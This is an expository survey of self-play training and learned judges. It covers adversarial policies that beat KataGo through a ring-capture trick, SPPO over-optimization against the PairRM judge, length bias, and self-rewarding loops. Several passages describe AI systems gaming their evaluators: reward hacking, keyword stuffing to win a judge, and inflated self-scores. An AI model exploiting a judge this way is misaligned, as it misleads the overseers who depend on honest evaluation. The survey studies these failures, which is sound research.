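Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish local progress, against current competitors, from historical progress, against earlier ones, and global progress, against new ones. Comparison with ancestors measures historical progress, so a program could beat every ancestor in its own line and still lose to a strategy that never appeared there. Simione and Nolfi report that competitive experiments had until then shown no evidence of long-term global progress, and that the most common outcome was a cycle.

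### An attacker trained against a frozen KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested whether this problem extends beyond small, weak programs. They studied KataGo, the best publicly available Go program at the time, which learned by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the probability of winning from a position. Before each move, a search uses the network to explore possible continuations. The amount of search is counted in "visits", and at 4,096 visits per move KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

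The researchers froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program, the attacker, to beat it. The attacker started from random weights and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. In ordinary self-play, a program's search assumes that the opponent plays as it does, but the attacker's search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Since a random network almost always loses to a strong one, the attacker trained first against early versions of KataGo, then against later ones, and then against KataGo with more search.

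The first attacker beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo used no search. It got KataGo to pass too early, then passed as well, which ended the game with the attacker ahead on points. After the researchers barred KataGo from passing while the result could still change, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They repeated the training against the patched program, and the new attacker found a more serious weakness. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, where a single move can take more than an hour on a good home computer. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

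The attacker plays Go so poorly that human amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and then used the same strategy unaided to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. In a typical loss, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

### Why copies of KataGo missed it

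Wang and colleagues suggest that self-play removes easily discovered weaknesses, because a copy will stumble on them and training will correct them. The ring weakness was harder to discover. The attack also worked on a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, so the remaining three quarters had not removed the weakness. KataGo became much stronger over that period, and a comparison with its earlier saved versions would probably have shown steady progress.

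According to a commenter on *Beyond the Board*, an online article about the attacks, the network has this weakness because rings of this kind are rare in self-play and what it learns from other fights between groups of stones does not carry over.

*Search-contempt* (2025) describes how a chess network's mistake about a position can help keep that position rare in self-play. Standard search favors moves the network rates highly, so if the network wrongly rates a position as good for White, Black tends to avoid moves that lead to it. When the position is avoided, no game corrects the estimate. The paper's modified search steers games toward such positions, which makes training more likely to correct the errors. The paper illustrates this with a single game, but the same mechanism could plausibly apply to KataGo, since a copy that misjudges rings is unlikely to try to capture one.

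### Defenses and new attacks

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with the ring attack under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new attackers against this defense and two others.

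One of the other defenses alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The last defense was a new Go program trained by self-play, which used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's, in case the convolutional design caused the weakness. The table gives some of the results. Its compute column compares the total compute used to train the attacker with that used to train the program it attacked.

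| Defended program | Attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's compute | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New trick with two sacrificed stones | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth-round ring attack | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
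| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring attack by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

The compute figure in the last row is high mostly because the vision transformer trained so briefly. Adapting the old attacker to it took less compute than training the defender had.

After nine rounds, the defended KataGo usually beat all the earlier attackers when it had at least 16 visits, and the separately trained attacker won only 4% of games against it at 4,096 visits. But it had become weaker at ordinary Go, losing to the original KataGo 66% of the time at equal search. Most of the new attacks varied the ring's size and shape in ways a human player would find unimportant.

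Tseng and colleagues conclude that the convolutional design is not the cause, and by elimination name self-play as a likely candidate. Playing only an identical opponent may discourage exploration. But all their programs learned through self-play, so they had no equally strong program trained another way for comparison, and the fault could lie in deep learning more generally.

Both teams suggest training against a varied population of opponents. Stored copies of the same program are the easiest way to add some variety, but it isn't clear that they add enough. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* reports slightly worse results with stored copies, but these are inconclusive because the training budget was small and none of the outside opponents in its tests had been trained to find hidden weaknesses. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID,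 which instead searches directly for situations in which an agent fails, without training an attacker.

### A player's weakness and a judge's error

KataGo has something like a learned judge, the network's estimate of who is winning. That estimate was badly wrong about rings of stones, but the rules of Go decided every game. When an attacker set up a position that exploited this error, KataGo lost under the rules, and the loss was correct training data for the next version. The weakness was in how KataGo played rather than in how games were scored, and it stayed hidden because copies of the program rarely tested it when they played each other.

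In self-play preference optimization, the learned judge does decide who wins. At the end of the two-answer example, the policy gives the wrong answer X 99.6% of the time. A developer could copy the KataGo experiment by freezing this policy and training an attacker to beat it, with the same judge picking the winner. An attacker that always gives the correct answer C would win about 30% of the time. Its best strategy is to give X too, which would win about half the time. The attack would therefore find no weakness, even though a careful reader would prefer C about 95% of the time.

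Comparing a model with its stored ancestors is no better as a check if the same judge scores the comparisons. For the ten rounds of that example, Cliff and Miller's grid would have the smooth shading that indicates steady progress if the judge's scores were used, but it would show steady decline if the comparisons were scored by the true preference.

Even with a flawed judge, a new opponent can reveal weaknesses that the judge recognizes, such as a policy stuck on one exploit when the judge prefers another. It may also produce answers so odd that a person reading them notices the judge's error, even though the score doesn't reflect it.

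Whether a failure counts as a scoring error depends on which rules are taken as correct. KataGo lost games by passing early under the computer rules its developers had chosen. Human players would normally agree to remove the attacker's hopeless stones before counting, and KataGo would then have won. Someone who takes the human convention as correct could fairly call these losses scoring errors.

The difference also affects how each weakness can be fixed. Adding ring positions to KataGo's training helped against the known attack because the games played from those positions ended with the right winner. Adding correct answers to the example's training data would not help unless the judge also changed, because the current judge would mark most of them as losers.

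## Nine rounds of self-play against a small preference model

The worked example used the update from SPPO, a method by Wu and colleagues. In SPPO, a small neural network decides which answer is better, much as the rules of Go decide who wins a game. Tang and colleagues later repeated the training and extended it from three rounds to nine. Over those nine rounds, the quality of the answers, as measured by a different judge, rose and then fell.

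### The judge and the training

The judge, PairRM, has 0.4 billion parameters, while the policy it judged has seven billion. According to LLM-Blender, the project that released it, PairRM takes a prompt with two candidate answers and scores each answer's quality relative to the other. A logistic function converts these relative scores into a win probability. Because an answer's score depends on the answer it is compared with, PairRM can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

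One reason to use such a small judge is to save compute. Five answers to a prompt make ten pairs, so a round with 20,000 prompts needs 200,000 comparisons.

Wu and colleagues started from Mistral-7B-Instruct, an openly available chat model. They took about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, without the answers that came with them, and used a different third in each round. On the answers that PairRM ranked best and worst of five, training minimized the average of

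[log(π_θ(y)/π_t(y)) − η(P̂(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2)]²

Here π_θ is the policy in training, and P̂ is the win rate estimated from PairRM's verdicts. The first term is how much training has raised the log-probability of answer y, and the second is how much the multiplicative weights update would raise it. With η at 1,000, an answer with a win rate of 0.7 has a target increase of 200, which training can't reach in practice, so the target only sets the direction and relative strength of the update.

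Each answer has its own target. Tang and colleagues contrast this with losses like the one in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which compare a winning answer with a losing one and can widen the gap between them without making the winner more probable.

Wu and colleagues tested the model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, both writes the opposing answers and judges the comparisons (*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, 2024). The model won 14.7% of the comparisons before training and 31.0% after three rounds of SPPO, while its average answer grew from 1,676 to 2,163 characters.

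### Why there are two win rates

The growth matters because language models used as judges tend to favor longer answers. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues attribute this to the amount of information in an answer, which rises with length, rather than to qualities that do not depend on length, such as correctness. A policy can therefore raise its AlpacaEval score by writing more.

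The length-controlled win rate is meant to remove the advantage of longer answers. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), AlpacaEval fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the two answers. It then estimates how often the model would win if the lengths were equal. The correction raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 0.93 to 0.98.

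By this measure, Wu and colleagues' policy improved from 17.1% to 28.5%. So most of the gain over three rounds survived the correction.

### The nine-round replication

Tang and colleagues kept SPPO's default settings and reported these results on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Round | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.36 | 24.04 | 1,802 |
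| 2 | 28.38 | 27.43 | 1,909 |
| 3 | 29.17 | 29.75 | 2,051 |
| 4 | 28.45 | 30.20 | 2,257 |
| 5 | 27.93 | 30.11 | 2,301 |
| 6 | 28.03 | 30.99 | 2,435 |
| 7 | 25.46 | 28.25 | 2,471 |
| 8 | 22.94 | 28.26 | 2,691 |
| 9 | 24.47 | 28.57 | 3,402 |

The length-controlled win rate peaks in round 3, then falls 4.7 points by round 9, ending below its round 1 value. The raw win rate stays between 28% and 31% from round 3 on. Answers get longer in every round, and by round 9 they are two thirds longer than in round 3.

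In round 1 the length-controlled win rate is higher than the raw one because it corrects for the policy's answers being shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's. The two figures nearly coincide in round 3, which suggests that GPT-4 Turbo's answers average about 2,000 characters. After that the policy's answers are longer than GPT-4 Turbo's, and the correction removes a growing advantage from length. A developer who looked only at the raw win rate would see it level off.

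Tang and colleagues say that performance starts to degrade from round 3, but the evidence for the early part of the decline is weak. A win rate near 29% on 805 instructions has a standard error of up to 1.6 points, and round 6 is only 1.1 points below the peak. The drop in rounds 7 to 9 is harder to attribute to chance, although it comes from a single run. Even the worst round is well above the starting model's 17.1%, so the later rounds lost only part of the early gain.

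### What a penalty changed

Tang and colleagues call the decline over-optimization and propose RSPO, which adds a penalty for distance from the reference policy to the SPPO loss. They tested several measures of distance. Reverse KL is the KL penalty of the earlier sections, KL(π, μ). Forward KL swaps the two policies, so it penalizes a policy for making the reference's usual answers rare. Compared with either KL, the χ² divergence puts a much heavier penalty on answers that the reference would hardly ever give.

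In round 3, a combination of forward and reverse KL worked best on Mistral-7B, with a length-controlled win rate of 35.4%. Reverse KL alone reached 34.2% and χ² 30.0%, while Wu and colleagues had published 28.5% for SPPO for the same round. Reverse KL alone was the best penalty for the other two base models in the table.

| Base model | SPPO, length-controlled (%) | RSPO, length-controlled (%) | SPPO, length | RSPO, length |
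|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28.53 | 35.44 | 2,163 | 2,286 |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.77 | 43.66 | 2,066 | 2,504 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 50.54 | 51.83 | 2,471 | 2,443 |

Results depend on both the type and strength of the penalty. On Llama-3-8B, forward KL alone scored about 37%, slightly worse than no penalty. With the same amount of reverse KL but a tenth as much forward KL, Mistral scored 32.2%. Tang and colleagues tuned the penalties for each base model but left SPPO at its defaults, so part of the 6.9-point gain may come from tuning.

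Several of the results don't fit the idea that these gains come from preventing drift, although a KL penalty does limit drift in theory.

The gains appear in round 3, when the unpenalized policy was at its best. Tang and colleagues report that reverse KL reduces the later decline, but their tables of penalized runs stop at round 3.

The penalized policies also wrote longer answers on two of the three base models. On Mistral-7B, strengthening the reverse KL or χ² penalty made answers even longer, and only forward KL shortened them. The starting model's answers were the shortest, so a penalty that kept the policy near it should have shortened answers too. Growing length therefore does not seem to be a reliable sign of drift, since the best of these policies wrote the longest answers.

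On held-out UltraFeedback prompts, PairRM preferred the penalized round-3 RSPO policy over the round-3 SPPO policy 57% of the time. If the penalty worked by stopping the policy from exploiting PairRM, it would probably lower the policy's win rate under PairRM. The policy instead did better with both PairRM, the training judge, and GPT-4 Turbo, so the penalty seems to have improved optimization more than it limited exploitation.

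The strength of the penalty supports the same conclusion. Tang and colleagues estimate reverse KL by the squared log-ratio between the policy and the reference, and add it to the loss with a weight λ of 0.5. If η stayed at 1,000, the log-ratio for an answer with a constant win rate would keep growing until it reached 1/λ times the one-round target, or 400 for an answer that wins 70% of the time. This corresponds to a penalty of τ = λ/η = 0.0005 in the worked example, where even a penalty of 0.02 did almost nothing. The calculation is rough because real networks fall far short of these targets, but it makes it hard to believe that the penalty helped by keeping the policy close to its starting point.

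Tang and colleagues suggest that the reference policy provides stable guidance throughout training. The penalty may also have preserved variety. Tang and colleagues measured how much the wording of sixteen answers to the same prompt overlapped, using Self-BLEU, which is lower for more varied answers. After three rounds, the score was 0.758 for SPPO and 0.691 with reverse KL. More varied samples give the judge more to choose from, which could help the policy whether or not the judge has a blind spot.

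### Did the policy drift into PairRM's errors?

Tang and colleagues present over-optimization as a hypothesis. They write in their lay summary that a model pushed too far "may learn to exploit imperfections in the feedback signal". One way to test this would be to have PairRM score each of the nine policies against a fixed opponent. If PairRM's score kept rising while the length-controlled win rate fell, that would support the hypothesis. If both fell, the cause would more likely be something else, such as damage from repeated fine-tuning.

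That series is missing. Tang and colleagues report PairRM results only for the round-3 RSPO policy against competing policies. Wu and colleagues report PairRM comparisons between policies from different rounds, but only for the first three rounds, before any decline.

They also ran a more informative check on those rounds. They sampled sixteen answers to each prompt from the trained policies, kept the one PairRM ranked highest, and argued from the results that three rounds had not over-optimized the policies. This reasoning is sensible, because if GPT-4 Turbo also rates PairRM's top-ranked answer as better, PairRM still separates that policy's good answers from its bad ones. The conclusion also agrees with the later replication, which peaked at round 3. Repeating the check in round 8 would have directly tested whether PairRM was still useful.

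Prompt reuse could also explain the decline. Wu and colleagues divided the prompts into thirds and used a different third in each round to prevent overfitting, which left no unused prompts after round 3. If the nine-round run kept to the same thirds, it began reusing prompts in round 4, when the length-controlled win rate starts to slip. The policy wrote new answers each time, so it could not simply memorize old ones, but it could still overfit to the prompts. A run with a separate set of prompts for each of the nine rounds would show whether reuse is the cause.

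AlpacaEval is also an imperfect check. It does not use PairRM, but its judge is another language model and may share some of PairRM's errors. The decline also appears only after the length correction. In round 9, most of the policy's answers are probably longer than GPT-4 Turbo's, so the estimate for equal lengths depends heavily on the fitted curve and less on comparisons between answers of similar length. The correction might penalize long answers too much when the extra length is useful. However, the raw win rate did not rise while answers grew by two thirds, even though the judge tends to favor longer answers, so the answers probably got worse in some other way.

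Scoring against an answer key would avoid these problems, but the evidence from answer keys covers only the early rounds. *S-SPPO* reports that three rounds of SPPO slightly raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 42.8% to 44.0% for Mistral-7B and from 76.4% to 78.2% for Llama-3-8B.

PairRM has a known preference for long answers, which could explain the growing length. Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with two other losses, IPO and DPO, using the same judge and fresh answers in each round. With IPO, the average answer grew from 1,693 characters in round 1 to 2,760 in round 3, while the length-controlled win rate fell from 23.8% to 20.1%. They attributed the growth to PairRM's preference. With DPO, answers grew to 2,189 characters and the win rate fell from 24.2% in round 2 to 22.3% in round 3. These runs resemble the later rounds of SPPO, but they reached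 that stage sooner and without reusing any prompts.

However, most of the later growth probably falls outside PairRM's input. LLM-Blender lists a maximum of 412 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer, which is roughly the first 1,650 characters at about four characters per English token. If the training runs kept this limit, PairRM would have processed only about half of an average answer by round 9, and it could not have directly rewarded the policy for adding the second half. A preference for length could still have an effect, because a policy that learns to write more on prompts with short answers may do the same on other prompts. The limit may also explain why nothing stopped the growth, since PairRM could not penalize padding or mistakes past the cutoff.

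The best evidence that PairRM's errors matter comes from training with a larger judge. Tang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with GPM-8B, a preference model about twenty times the size of PairRM. Without a penalty, the result was comparable to that of RSPO with PairRM, so replacing the judge helped about as much as adding the penalty. With GPM-8B, the penalty added only about 0.44 points, compared with 4.9 points with PairRM. This suggests that PairRM was limiting the policy in the early rounds. Neither judge's run on Llama-3-8B reached rounds 7 to 9, so the comparison doesn't show what happened there.

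Drift is a plausible explanation of the late decline, but the nine-round table doesn't establish it. These runs also can't isolate the role of the moving opponent, because SPPO, RSPO, DPO and IPO all compared answers from the current policy in every round, and no run was against stored answers from the starting model. Length growth also occurs in self-rewarding training, where the judge changes along with the policy, so it doesn't require a frozen judge.

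### Confident verdicts on near-identical answers

*S-SPPO* examines a more specific fault in PairRM. The paper measures how similar in meaning the winning and losing answers in SPPO's training pairs are. It uses an encoder, a small model that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and compares the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. PairRM still produced large margins over one half for the winner at similarities above 0.9, although one would expect the margin to shrink toward zero as the similarity S approaches 1. The paper's lay summary says the judge "confidently picks an arbitrary winner". The pattern held for all three encoders tested.

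This fault should matter more as self-play goes on. Suppose that in an early round a real difference in quality adds 0.10 to an answer's margin and a quirk of the judge, such as a preference for bullet points, adds 0.05. The policy then learns mainly from the real difference. If its answers later become so alike that the real difference adds only 0.01 while the quirk still adds 0.05, five sixths of the training signal comes from the quirk. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the training signal can get worse even if the judge stays the same. The real differences would stay large for longer if the policy's answers were compared with a fixed set of weaker answers.

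It is unclear how quickly this happens. In Tang and colleagues' results for SPPO, Self-BLEU rose only from 0.751 to 0.758 over the first three rounds, so the answers had barely become more alike in wording. They may have converged later, but the published scores cover only those rounds.

Random errors in the verdicts mostly slow training down, while a consistent preference for some feature is a blind spot. *S-SPPO* mentions both possibilities, "spurious cues or reward-model noise", but its plots of margin against similarity cannot distinguish them. Checking what the winners of such pairs have in common, starting with length, could do so.

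Some of the confident verdicts may be right, because an encoder may rate two answers to the same prompt as nearly identical even when one contains a serious mistake. The answers share a topic and much of their vocabulary. *S-SPPO* acknowledges that a single negation sign can reverse the meaning of a mathematical answer, so it limits its claims to general conversation.

The remedy has two parts. One pulls the training target toward one half according to similarity:

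P_c = 1/2 + (1 − S)(P̂ − 1/2)

For an answer with an estimated win rate of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.95 to its rival, the adjusted value is 0.52. With η at 1,000, the target in the loss falls from 400 to 20. The signal fades as the answers converge, much as it fades against a fixed opponent once the policy is far ahead. The other part adds a term to the loss that pushes apart the policy's internal representations of the winning and losing answers, to keep the policy from collapsing into a single way of answering.

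After three rounds on Mistral-7B, the length-controlled win rate was 30.8%, compared with 28.5% for SPPO. The comparison on Llama-3-8B is more interesting because SPPO had gotten worse on other benchmarks with that model. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades answers in 80 multi-turn conversations from 1 to 10. Arena-Hard measures win rates on difficult open-ended questions.

| Method on Llama-3-8B | Round | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard (%) |
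|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 1 | 31.73 | 8.01 | 31.0 |
| SPPO | 2 | 35.15 | 7.97 | 30.1 |
| SPPO | 3 | 38.77 | 7.93 | 29.8 |
| *S-SPPO* | 1 | 31.33 | 8.03 | 30.0 |
| *S-SPPO* | 2 | 37.07 | 8.21 | 30.6 |
| *S-SPPO* | 3 | 40.95 | 8.22 | 31.5 |

*S-SPPO* calls SPPO's decline on Arena-Hard a "severe performance collapse", but that wording is too strong for a drop of 1.2 points. SPPO's AlpacaEval score rose by seven points over the same rounds, and SPPO improved on all three benchmarks with Mistral-7B. The consistent direction of the Llama results is some evidence of a problem, but a small one.

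The researchers also trained Llama-3-8B with each part of the remedy alone, using a newer version of the AlpacaEval judge that gives higher scores. SPPO reached 44.8%, the repulsion term alone 45.2%, the adjusted targets alone 46.2%, and both together 47.5%. Most of the improvement thus came with the adjusted targets, as one would expect if overconfident verdicts were doing harm. Accuracy on GSM8K was also slightly higher than with SPPO, by 0.2 points on Mistral-7B and 0.7 on Llama-3-8B. As with RSPO, however, training stopped at round 3, so it is unknown whether the remedy would prevent a decline like the one in rounds 7 to 9. Answers also still grew longer, averaging 2,287 characters on Llama-3-8B after three rounds, compared with 2,066 for SPPO.

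The adjustment cannot correct a judge that prefers the wrong answer. *S-SPPO* presents this as a safety feature, because the judge alone decides which answer wins, and an encoder's mistake can weaken an update but never reverse it. In the worked example's two-answer game, the wrong answer X would still beat the correct answer C. If the encoder rated X and C as different in meaning, the adjustment would barely slow the drift.

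## Self-rewarding models

SPPO keeps its judge, PairRM, fixed while the policy changes. A self-rewarding model both writes and scores the answers, so each round of training changes the judge along with the policy. This could remove some of the judge's errors, but it could also make the judge worse at detecting the policy's mistakes.

### One model in both roles

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) built such a loop from Meta's openly available Llama 2 70B. They first trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 example judgments, each with a short justification and a score out of 5. A model wrote the judgments, and the researchers kept only those that ranked the answers as people had. The judge's initial training therefore drew on some human evidence, but later rounds added no more.

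They call this first model M1. Each later round has four steps:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores every answer three times, and the average becomes the answer's score.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest scores form a pair, and DPO trains the model on it. A tie produces no pair.

Two such rounds produced M2 and M3. GPT-4, which had not scored the training pairs, then compared the models on 256 prompts, reading each pair of answers in both orders. M2 beat M1 in 55.5% of comparisons and lost in 11.7%, and M3 beat M2 in 47.7% and lost in 12.5%. The rest were ties.

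| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate (%) | Average length (characters) | Judging accuracy (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 9.94 | 1,092 | 78.7 | 60.27 |
| M2 | 15.38 | 1,552 | 80.4 | 59.29 |
| M3 | 20.44 | 2,552 | 81.7 | 57.70 |

Judging accuracy is how often the model's scores ranked two human-written answers in the same order as people did. It rose in both rounds, although the new training data contained no examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model that follows instructions better also follows the instructions for judging better.

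The evidence that the answers improved is less clear. GPT-4 judged the AlpacaEval comparisons too, and the raw win rates don't account for the answers more than doubling in length. Yuan and colleagues also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote each answer. Later models had a larger lead over a baseline trained only on the human-written answers. This is useful evidence of improvement, but the test was small and human readers may also favor longer answers.

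The paper's main results also include five benchmarks scored against answer keys. By contrast, accuracy fell in both rounds on four of these, including GSM8K, and stayed flat on the fifth. The paper describes performance as roughly maintained and notes that the training prompts had little to do with these tasks. Declines of this size could come from ordinary forgetting as easily as from drift.

The loop also relied on an outside judge. Every 200 training steps, Anthropic's Claude 2 compared the latest version's answers with the previous version's, and the researchers used the results to decide when to stop each round. Yuan and colleagues leave open whether reward hacking can occur in their setup, and three models are too few to settle the question.

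### Training the model to judge

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) argues that a loop of this kind will stall, or overfit to its own scores, if the model's judging does not improve as fast as its answers. It gives the model a third role, the meta-judge, which compares two of the model's written judgments of the same answer and picks the more accurate one. Training then makes judgments like that one more likely. The researchers ran four rounds on Llama-3-8B-Instruct but trained its judging only in the first two. They used seven answers to each prompt and eleven judgments of each answer.

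The meta-judge soon developed strong biases. When two judgments gave different scores, it chose the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. It also came to favor whichever judgment came first. After two rounds of training on these choices, the judge's average score for answers from the starting model rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5. The starting model had not changed, so the rise was inflation. Raising every score equally does not change which answer wins, but scores crowded near the maximum make good answers harder to tell apart.

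The judge also favored long answers. To counteract this, the researchers chose the shortest answer scoring near the top as the winner and the longest answer scoring near the bottom as the loser. A parameter ρ sets how close to the highest or lowest score an answer must be to qualify, and setting it to 0 turns the control off. Average length stayed near 2,000 characters, but only because the researchers raised ρ from 0 in the first round to 0.4 in the fourth. In a comparison run without judge training, length stayed steady with ρ at 0.1. Training the judge may therefore have strengthened its preference for length, although the two runs differed in other ways by then.

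The table shows how the policy and its judging changed. GPT-4 Turbo judged the AlpacaEval comparisons. The next column shows how often the model agreed with GPT-4 when ranking 170 pairs of answers that the starting model wrote. The last column shows its agreement with human rankings of answers in the Open Assistant dataset.

| Model | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | Agreement with GPT-4 (%) | Agreement with people (%) |
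|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 25.47 | 51.48 | 63.20 |
| Round 1 | 27.85 | 56.54 | 57.73 |
| Round 2 | 32.66 | 55.05 | 66.64 |
| Round 3 | 35.45 | 58.63 | 63.35 |
| Round 4 | 39.44 | 57.44 | 62.96 |
| Round 4 without judge training | 35.49 | 52.97 | 61.48 |

Judge training seems to have helped the policy, which finished four points ahead of the comparison run and about level with SPPO using PairRM. The judging results are more mixed. With 170 pairs, the standard error is nearly 4 points, so the gain in agreement with GPT-4 is suggestive at best. Agreement with people peaked in round 2 and then fell to its starting level, while the AlpacaEval score kept rising. The paper suggests the model's answers had by then become too different from human-written ones.

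Neither paper tested the judge on answers from the latest policy, where drift would do the most damage. A judge can get better at ranking answers written by humans or by the starting model and still start to miss flaws in the answers it will score in the next round.

### Rising scores without any training

A model's scores can diverge from human opinion even if its weights never change. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one model act as both author and judge of college application essays. The judge scored an essay from 1 to 10 and wrote feedback, the author revised the essay, and the cycle repeated five times. They started with 23 human-written essays and used either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in both roles. Three people then graded each version by the same rubric, without seeing the earlier drafts or the feedback.

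With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores started close to the human graders' scores but then rose well above them, and the human scores fell at the last revision. The judge and the human graders agreed throughout only on grammar and punctuation. According to the human graders, the essays' depth, detail and style stopped improving after the first revision or got worse in the later ones.

Several conditions affected the gap:

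- It was wide when author and judge saw the same number of earlier drafts, and statistically insignificant when one saw more than the other.
- Showing both roles three earlier drafts instead of one widened it.
- It was smaller with GPT-4, whose later essays also improved according to the human graders.

Pan and colleagues propose that author and judge exploit the same shortcuts because they are the same model, but shared weights alone cannot explain the inflated scores. In their control, a second GPT-3.5 judge with the same weights saw each essay without the preceding exchange and gave scores similar to the human ones. The shared history seems to matter more, perhaps because a judge that has just asked for a change tends to reward an essay that makes it. Pan and colleagues did not pair an author with a different model as judge, which would have tested their hypothesis directly.

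Automated prompt writing can produce a similar failure. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimizer that rewrote a model's instructions to raise a judge's scores. The judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, so the optimizer made the model open every explanation with boilerplate full of them. The judge had agreed with human labels on 80% of the 15 cases used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

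### Why sharing a judge might make drift worse

The argument against self-judging is that a model's errors in writing and judging are correlated, and that they can grow. A model that has learned something false will tend both to write the false claim and to accept it when judging, so it will catch fewer of these mistakes than an independent judge would. The errors can grow because an update that makes a wrong answer more probable also changes the weights that will judge it next time.

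The two-answer game from the worked example shows what is at stake. The judge there preferred the wrong answer X with a constant probability of 0.7. If that probability is instead p_t in round t, the log-odds of X rise by η(p_t − 0.5) in each round, and its share x after T rounds satisfies

log(x/(1 − x)) = log(0.01/0.99) + η Σ (p_t − 0.5)

where the sum runs over those rounds. With η = 5 and a constant judge, X reaches 36% of answers after four rounds. If p_t grows by 0.05 per round, X reaches 71%. If it shrinks by 0.05 per round, X peaks at 11% and is back to 1% after nine rounds. Self-judging can therefore be much worse than a frozen judge or much better, depending on which way the judge's error moves.

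An extreme case of correlated error appears in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), which offers theoretical guarantees for self-rewarding training. Its reward for an answer is the log-probability that the current policy gives to it, rather than a written verdict. Putting that reward into the multiplicative update in place of the win rate gives

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1+η)

Common answers become more common and rare ones disappear. With η = 1, if X begins at 40% of answers, it falls to about 4% in three rounds, and if it begins at 60%, it rises to about 96%. This kind of self-reward improves the policy when its most probable answer is right and reinforces the error when that answer is wrong.

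Whether written verdicts behave like this needs to be tested empirically. *Survival is the Only Reward* (2026) asserts that a model paired with a checker model tends toward reward hacking "via tacit cooperation", but the argument here requires only overlapping errors. Research on self-preference, the tendency of models to rate their own text above other text, provides better evidence. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) cites a finding by Panickssery and colleagues that the better a model recognizes its own text, the more it favors that text. *One Bias After Another* (2026) warns that a reward model biased toward its base model's style may inflate the rewards of a policy built from the same base.

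Much of the measured self-preference may come from uncertainty on hard questions, where a judge that can't tell which answer is right may pick its own wrong answer by chance. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four well-known studies and found that this uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured effect on average. Half of the reported self-preference results lost statistical significance once the comparison took it into account.

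Self-preference is only indirectly relevant to self-play because both answers come from the same model, so a general preference for that model's style favors neither. Self-preference causes drift only if the judge favors the more typical answer, as the log-probability reward does. Using a different judge may not be enough to prevent drift. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found that wrong answers from a self-judged policy also fooled judges from other model families.

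### Whether judging improves along with answering

The usual defense of self-rewarding models is that judging and answering draw on the same abilities, so a better policy should also be a better judge. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, so a model could correct mistakes it still makes. A frozen judge cannot improve and will eventually face answers unlike any it learned from. The rise in judging accuracy from M1 to M3 supports this defense, but the later rounds of Meta-Rewarding are evidence against it.

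*Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (2025) offers more direct support, from a loop in which one component writes search problems, another solves them and a third acts as judge. When the researchers did not train the judge, reward hacking appeared by the third cycle. Training it on either self-generated or real data substantially reduced the reward hacking, but progress still leveled off after several cycles.

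The source of the judge's training labels seems to matter. *J-Zero* (2026) also trains its judge during the loop, but requires labels that do not depend on the judge's own verdicts, because training on those verdicts could reinforce its biases. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) studied systems that control robots and vehicles, in which a judge decides whether each new version replaces the old one. A judge retrained on its own labels accepted worse versions.

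Training the same weights to generate and judge can also move a model further from its starting point for reasons unrelated to judge errors. Batjargal and Tomuro (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, trained a three-billion-parameter model to write programs, using unit tests as the reward. In one version, they also trained the same weights to repair failed programs and, with a much smaller loss weight, to pick the better of two programs. After five rounds, this version's KL divergence from the starting model was about 34 times that of the version trained only to write programs.

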